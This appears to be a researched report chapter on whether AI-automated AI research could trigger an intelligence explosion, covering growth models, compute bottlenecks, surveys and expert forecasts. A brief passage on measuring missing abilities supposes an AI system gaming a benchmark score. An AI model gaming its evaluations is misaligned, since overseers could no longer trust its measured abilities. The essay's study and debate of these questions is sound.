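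Larger models are another possible cause. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 with an unusually high score, some outside analysts noted that it seemed to belong to a new class of models, bigger than Anthropic's earlier Opus line. They guessed that training it had taken about 10^27 FLOP. If size explained the jump, progress should have slowed again once Anthropic had switched to the larger models. Kaplan said that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but Mythos Preview could be one of the exceptions.

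METR saw the actual figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Scores for newer, unreleased models also made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. This is fairly strong evidence against the objection, although readers can't verify it. Compute may still have grown at its usual pace and brought its usual gains while something else improved faster.

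The 80% estimate does not fit easily with Greenblatt's numbers. If doubling the pace of progress takes a fivefold speed-up of labour, AI must have made Anthropic's staff more than four times as fast by October to account for most of a doubling. Greenblatt had thought even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely with Mythos Preview. The models improved a great deal after that, so he and METR could both be right. Extra labour may also bring more progress than he assumes, or METR may be overestimating AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff were already getting some help from AI before October 2025, which also complicates the baseline.

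If METR is broadly right, AI can speed up AI research considerably without training runs having to grow faster than before. That supports the case for AI-driven progress beyond scaling, but so far AI is mostly helping people do their jobs. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including the details of the bottlenecks METR examined.

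## Mathematical models of self-improvement and its limits

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Toby Ord quotes this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), but accepts that AI might improve itself without growth becoming explosive. Economic models of research allow for both outcomes, because better AI can do more research while each discovery usually makes the next one harder to find.

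### The standard growth model

Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work an AI system does on a given set of chips, and let R be research effort. The usual model is

(dA/dt)/A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

- The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, and k is a constant.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.
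- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort brings half the growth rate once A has doubled.

While people do the research, a company can keep A growing steadily only by hiring more of them. Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and the equation becomes

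(dA/dt)/A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with a threshold of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold by counting research papers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, twice as many AI researchers will need 1.5 times as long to write them. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many, they will need three quarters as long.

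Take β = 1. At λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the last. At λ = 0.7, it takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, roughly Forethought's estimate of the pace in early 2025, the later ones take:

| Doubling of A | Months at r = 1.2 | Months at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 13.8 |
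| 10th | 1.7 | 39.0 |
| All ten together | 35 | 182 |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only 46 months in total, so the model predicts infinite efficiency in under four years. That is impossible, so r must fall below 1 at some point, though nobody knows how much progress would come first. Some steps also take a fixed time. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, but the tenth doubling in the table takes less than two months. Developers could get around this by training an existing AI model further, but it isn't clear how much they could improve it that way.

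*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months if the initial doubling time is 4.5 months. The estimate of λ is surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Other models of AI research don't allow a λ above 1. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

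The ratio r therefore determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, rather than 23%, because the example measures research by the cumulative total, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 and β to 1.43.

Even if r is below 1, full automation could bring a burst of progress because the number of researchers would jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one working day. That comes to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's models. Forethought considers a scenario in which such a jump cuts the doubling time of efficiency to one month. At r = 0.7, efficiency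 would rise about 30-fold within a year, but after about 14 months the doubling time would be back to six months and would keep lengthening.

### Estimates of r

When both software efficiency and research effort have grown at steady rates for a while, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency quadruples every year while effort doubles, r is 2. This is convenient because nobody has to measure λ and β separately. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with published ones:

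| Field or study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Forethought, several fields | | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values that would mean a slowdown. The second vision estimate and the language model estimate come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research and its results are very imperfect. For example, they counted the people who had published papers in each field, but many advances in language models come from companies that publish little, and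 some come from neighbouring fields. If the number of uncounted researchers grew faster than the number counted, the true r is lower than the estimate.

Most of the estimates also use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how cheaply it can run a finished model. A method that halves the cost of training may not make the model any cheaper to run. It would let the company train a better model instead, and nobody knows how many extra researchers running on the old model would match the gain from a better one.

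A more serious problem is that training compute grew rapidly throughout the period of the estimates. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose advantage grew with scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers might get much less for the same effort, and r would be lower than the historical data suggest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

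ability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms make no difference until the company gets more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, and we can't tell from the historical record how many they would find.

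Other errors may push estimates of r the other way. Most leave out post-training and better tools for agents, which have brought large gains. On balance, an r above 1 is quite plausible, but the evidence doesn't justify treating 1.2 or 1.9 as a measurement of what would happen after full automation.

### When research also needs experiments

So far, the model has treated research as pure labour. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

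F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants the most research for its money will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

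With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L both start at 1, output is 1. As labour grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to zero and output approaches 2. Unlimited labour therefore only doubles research output. Other values of σ give very different results:

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
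| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The argument that compute will prevent an intelligence explosion requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, to be below 1. At 0.5, the bottleneck would be obvious almost immediately. A value slightly below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large burst. At 0.9, for example, research could in principle become hundreds of times as fast before it hit the limit, although getting close to that limit would take an astronomical amount of labour.

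*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines this function with the growth model. If σ is above 1, progress still explodes when λ is greater than β. If σ is 1, an explosion requires λ × (1 − γ) to be greater than β, so with equal weights λ must be more than twice β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which seems implausible.

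To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The simpler version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace compute.

The other version measures experiments by how many runs near the size of a frontier model a company can afford. Compute got cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to salaries. With this measure, the same data give a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

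Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data consist of only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute went to research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same company and year, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did, and the second version's result depends heavily on that assumption. The first version's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

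The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. If they can, clever researchers can learn a lot from a fixed set of chips, but otherwise every serious idea needs a test near frontier scale. Better algorithms don't automatically help, because companies use them to build more capable frontier models, and testing an idea on those models still takes as many chips as before. The findings on scale-dependent methods support the pessimistic view, since a small test could have missed much of the transformer's advantage. On the other hand, researchers have successfully used scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones.

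AI could also relieve the bottleneck by choosing better experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. In the CES function, this efficiency gain acts like an increase in K. With σ = 0.5 and unlimited labour, output is 2K, so doubling what researchers learn from each chip would double the limit from 2 to 4. However, the tests used small experiments, which may not carry over to frontier scale.

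### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume an extreme version of the pessimistic view, in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. On that assumption, adding more AI researchers would make no difference, so software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Their forecast shows what would follow if compute is the bottleneck, but it isn't evidence that compute is the bottleneck.

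In their model, compute helps twice. Larger training runs make models more capable directly, and more experiments lead to better algorithms. If the compute for both grows at the same rate, then

growth of METR's time horizon = c × growth of compute

Here c is a constant estimated from past data. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share a recipe. Ten times the training compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was roughly the same in both families.

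They then used OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The two families also give weak evidence that the benefit of extra compute shrinks at larger scales, which would make the delays longer.

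An appendix adds human researchers to the model. If their number keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes so little difference only because its growth stays slow. With the same numbers, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep the time horizon on its old trend. Companies can't hire that fast, but they might be able to increase the number of AI agents they run that quickly. This would work only if labour can replace experiments reasonably well, which the appendix assumes by using a CES function with σ = 1.

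The forecast already looks too pessimistic about the near future. It starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but in METR's newer figures it has doubled about every four months since 2023. METR also judged that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in compute, which is hard to explain if only compute matters. The forecast is still a useful warning about the 2030s, because rapid progress while compute is growing quickly doesn't show what would happen once that growth slows.

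### When people still do part of the research

The standard model describes progress after AI has automated all research. Tadepalli asks whether progress could accelerate indefinitely while people still do a shrinking share of the research, and objects to counting all researchers in the same unit. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. Similarly, many copies of a weak model may not be able to replace one good researcher.

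Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If AI handles 90% of the tasks with unlimited efficiency, people can concentrate on the other 10%. When no task can make up for another, research becomes at most ten times as fast, as in the earlier formula for speeding up part of a project. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity between tasks, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. AI has to take over more tasks to raise that limit. But if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, it has to spread the same compute over more tasks, and progress slows again. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1.

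For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the lengths of 96 tasks in its test. Under the fitted distribution, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The resulting estimate is 3.45.

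These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. That figure depends on which values one considers plausible, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an explosion. In 80% of the draws, efficiency was the weaker of the two.

The high figure for capability depends on assuming that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Most of METR's tasks are well specified, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed mainly at judging evidence and deciding what to try next. If AI still can't do part of research for such reasons, a longer time horizon won't automate that part, and the true capability figure could be far lower. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. Tadepalli's finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck therefore means only that efficiency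 is likely a tighter limit than capability, since experiments might limit progress more than either.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient takes about 2.7 times as much research effort and adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to make research 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

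The best available estimate of the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. It is based on the 16-point difference in score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and it assumes that AI made no difference to productivity at first but had quadrupled it by 2026, the increase Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the gain is about 4% per point.

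But 9% is an average over more than a year, and whether the loop can sustain itself depends on the gain from the next point. The developers in METR's 2025 trial were slower with AI, so the early points may have been worth very little. If the last eight points brought the whole fourfold gain, each was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the whole gain was only twofold, each of those eight was worth about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues rightly conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Progress can still be much faster than before, as METR found at Anthropic, even if it can't keep accelerating on its own.

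A real acceleration could also be short. If AI can improve only some of the steps in training, the remaining steps soon limit the gain. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with new model designs.

### Where data efficiency and continual learning fit

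In these models, a method that learns more from each token usually counts as a rise in A. If a model of the same size needs a tenth of the text, training takes a tenth of the compute. Forethought makes this connection too, but adds that data efficiency and compute efficiency won't match perfectly. They can even move in opposite directions. The Slowrun contestants' models learned about ten times as much from their text as a standard model would, but used thousands of times more compute than a simple baseline, which is a large fall in A as it is usually defined.

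It makes more sense to treat data as a separate input, as Cunningham and colleagues do in one of their models. If good text or suitable training tasks run short, better algorithms and more researchers add less and less to an AI system's abilities. Data efficiency would then matter because it removes a bottleneck, even if it uses more compute. This is most likely to matter in fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect real-world feedback to be slow and expensive. A company can test a faster training program in minutes but may wait months to learn whether a drug works.

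None of these models has a separate variable for continual learning, but it could affect several of them. An AI researcher that remembered last month's failed experiments would do more useful work with the same compute, which Tadepalli counts as efficiency. If it could also do jobs that require weeks of learning, such as running a long project, AI could do a larger share of tasks. Updating weights during use might also shorten the wait for new training runs. If models learned from their work, wider use would supply more data, adding a feedback loop from customers to the model.

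Cunningham and colleagues mention a more dramatic possibility, in which AI at first accelerates only work that is easy to check. While doing that work, it might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights in use, which could quickly spread progress to the broader abilities that had lagged behind. This is essentially the hope that automated research will find what Sutskever thinks is missing. The equations can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because they describe a steady flow of improvements, not the chance of a particular discovery.

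Public data are weakest on the parameters that matter most in these models. In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research, and none on what share of research spending goes to running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not disclose the share itself. The elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is just as uncertain, with published estimates ranging from zero to well above 1.

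Companies could measure that elasticity by randomly giving some teams more AI labour and others more compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

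## What researchers and forecasters conclude

Companies have not published such measurements, so anyone forecasting the effects of automated research has to rely on judgement. Well-informed people reach very different conclusions, partly because some think AI could automate research first and discover continual learning afterwards, while others think the lack of continual learning might hold AI back.

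### Surveys of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom two thirds worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

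Probably far fewer than 475 people answered the question about AGI, because the questions on each topic were optional. About 55% of respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. If the response rate for the AGI question was similar, the 76% would describe the views of 150 to 260 people. On reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed to reach human level would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Anyone who believes that will doubt that scaling up language models is enough.

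The wording also leaves room for very different views. Reasoning models were only a few months old, so some respondents may have counted large-scale RL as a current approach and others as a new one. Someone who expected the missing idea within a year could have given the same answer as someone who expected it to take fifty. The report did list some capabilities as missing, including the ability to learn continuously, as The Decoder noted.

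Nobody seems to have repeated the question in 2026. A November survey asked AI researchers a different question and found that over half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The same month, a Stanford report concluded that scaling was hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). If this means that larger runs no longer help, it is hard to reconcile with the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. It is much more plausible if it means that larger runs cost too much for what they add.

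Members of the forecasting panel LEAP gave a median forecast of 2050 for the arrival of AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's demanding definition, which requires AI to beat top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the cost of a person. The panel answered in April and May, before AI's biggest results in mathematics. Lee contrasts this forecast with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain next year whether the prediction came true.

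### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

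The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

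This record is a good reason to distrust late dates from surveys, but it is weaker evidence on whether progress needs more than scaling. Most of the misses Todd lists concern either company revenue or benchmarks with checkable answers, where RL works best. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. We would expect roughly this pattern if models were improving very quickly at what developers can train them on and more slowly at everything else.

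Company forecasts can also be too bold. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, gave this about a 6% chance. It also worked out the milestones this would require, such as AI that by September 2026 makes research engineers about five times as fast and usually completes engineering tasks that take a person many months.

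Anthropic's forecast will probably prove wrong, because OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in November. But Redwood Research's article underestimated progress on benchmarks. It extrapolated METR's time horizon and predicted that models would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a level they reached in April.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

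Progress in mathematics also led Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his timelines. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel points out that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks mathematics moved so fast because its results can be verified. A company can similarly check whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or produces a smarter model, so he expects AI research to speed up in the same way, and automated researchers to find ways to give models the learning abilities they still lack.

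Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want recipes that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand their subject and get limited value from a long list of settled conjectures.

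His example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already knew that attention was useful. If so, a system that kept combining known ideas might have found it without a major new insight.

This is plausible but benefits from hindsight. In 2015 known ideas could be combined in countless ways, and a system would have had to test many of them to find the transformer. Checking a proof takes little compute and gives a definite result, while a training experiment takes far more and gives a noisy result about one model at one scale. A small test would probably have been enough to show that the transformer worked, but it would miss an idea that helps only at frontier scale.

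### Can developers measure the missing abilities?

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, argued that he had skipped the hard part. Before a system can improve its score on an ability, someone has to define a score that captures that ability and that the system can't game. She thinks turning vague concepts into such measures is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. They include the loss on unseen text, how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematics problems it can solve, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that better learning methods tend to help everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming,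 and both proved useful far beyond those tasks.

His measures vary a lot in quality. Loss is precise, but it doesn't capture the gains from RL. The general relativity test would be extremely hard to pass, because Einstein relied on physics and geometry from the 18th and 19th centuries, and researchers can't measure improvement with a test that every system fails. New video games are much better because they test learning directly, developers can keep some of them secret, and a system can be scored within hours.

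But a video game is still a poor substitute for a job. To find out whether an AI still knows a job a year after learning it, researchers would have to wait a year or trust a faster test that might leave out what matters. Simulated jobs could shorten the wait, but someone would have to make them realistic. Wu's objection is therefore strongest for continual learning, which Patel considered the main obstacle in 2025, and weaker for data efficiency, which researchers can measure by training models on a fixed amount of text.

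Her other objection was that Patel assumes AI will automate data production. He replies that his study with Han found that better data was the main source of pretraining progress, and that public datasets improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in medicine or law, so an automated researcher could do it too.

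That answers the objection for pretraining but not for RL. Patel himself has argued that companies rely on experts to write worked examples for RL. An automated researcher could reduce this need by inventing a method that learns from fewer examples. But Patel's argument is supposed to explain this breakthrough, so it can't assume the breakthrough from the start.

Patel still thinks current models lack basic learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he now expects progress in one narrow field, AI research, to fix this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that if a human-like learner were close, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". He now expects the same kind of training to produce the researchers that will replace it. The two views are consistent, since a clumsy method can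 lead to a better one. However, there is no public example yet of an automated researcher discovering a major new way of learning.

### Four forecasts and their reasons

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | 10 to 20% for the same outcome; median of 2040 for full automation |
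| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | At least 60% for AI that could build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil explained their forecasts in a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. He thinks data inefficiency and similar weaknesses would then "melt away" fairly quickly, leaving AI that learns flexibly from all sorts of experience.

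Erdil mainly doubts the acceleration, which would require better AI to keep getting much more research out of the same computers and roughly the same data through many rounds of improvement. He doesn't think the evidence is good enough to consider this likely. His reason doesn't depend on continual learning being especially hard. Without the acceleration, continual learning, like other advances, would come from research at a more ordinary pace.

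Kokotajlo's forecast depends on companies automating research early enough and on progress then exploding in time. If the first has a 75% chance, the chance that the second follows must be above two thirds for the combined probability to exceed 50%. The growth models don't support that much confidence, because most published ranges include both values at which software progress would sustain itself and values at which it wouldn't. If an explosion had even odds of following automation, the combined probability would be about 37%, which is between the two forecasts. However, a brief burst of progress might be enough to produce superhuman AI, which would make Kokotajlo's figure more reasonable.

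Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases his forecast in *Automating AI Research* on public benchmarks. He lists several tests of research engineering that models have nearly mastered. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Models did less well at finetuning small models to improve their test scores, where the best systems got 25 to 28% and human researchers got 51%.

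Clark grants that AI can't yet come up with radical new ideas but doubts that it needs to. He argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. None of the evidence he lists involves continual learning, and his view is nearly the opposite of Sutskever's. One weakness of his argument is that each round of scaling and fixing needs more compute. This process could keep AI improving while companies keep buying chips, but it is a weaker reason to expect an explosion if the supply of chips is fixed. Clark also says that engineering may be easier to automate than research, and the failures of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested later that year suggest he was right.

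Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on language models, draws a different conclusion from much the same progress. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years (Lambert, 2026, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*). He thinks this would make experiments much easier but wouldn't make the models themselves dramatically different. He suspects that researchers inside the companies see engineering accelerate and assume that other AI progress will speed up too. He also thinks Sutskever announced an age of research too early, because coding agents are only now beginning to bring it about by making good ideas easier to try.

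### What could prevent superintelligence

In September 2026, Patel asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036, and to name the most likely technical reason (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). The question assumed this outcome, so their answers don't show that any of them thought it likely.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a scenario in which continual learning proves too hard to solve, and models become extremely good at anything people turn into a benchmark or training task but remain much worse in the real world. He considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.

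John Schulman agreed with Millidge, pointing to models' weak judgement and their inability to check their own work well enough. Each new model impresses people for a month or so, until they notice its faults, and he thinks this cycle may repeat more often than anyone expects. A model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, wondered how far today's combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If much better learners exist but look nothing like a transformer, millions of automated researchers could spend years refining the wrong design.

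Millidge's scenario is a problem for Patel and Kokotajlo only if an automated researcher needs continual learning. The existing tests are too short to settle this. An attempt in TasteVal lasts at most five days, and the agents that wrote papers had six, whereas a human researcher uses lessons from failed projects years later. Written notes might be enough for an AI, since experiments leave good records, but in Epoch AI's board-game test, models with notes did not steadily improve.

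### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI set out to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it published figures on how much its staff used coding agents. eWeek covered the figures and announced in its headline that the intern was here.

That is a fair description if an intern is someone who does useful work but needs a lot of help, as OpenAI's agents did on longer tasks. A stricter definition would require an intern to finish a modest project alone, which the agents could not do reliably. The March 2028 target will be harder to meet by defining it loosely, but OpenAI could still make it much more informative by naming a test in advance, such as a research project that outside experts would judge without knowing who did it.

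### Interest and selection

Staff at the leading AI companies are especially useful judges of progress because, unlike outsiders, they can try unreleased models and see which experiments worked. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including Schulman, Pachocki and Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary.

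People often suspect AI companies of exaggerating to attract money. Fortune (2025) observed that predictions of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. A request for ways to slow down is harder to explain this way, although it also makes the companies' products sound powerful. Sceptics have interests too. Sutskever's company has far less compute than its largest rivals, so it can attract investors more easily if ideas matter more than scale. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to measurements than to confident claims.

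Selection may matter even more, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join a frontier company, while many AAAI respondents had built careers on other approaches. Patel introduced his three September guests as friends. Forecasters also share sources. Clark and Patel both rely heavily on figures from METR and Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.
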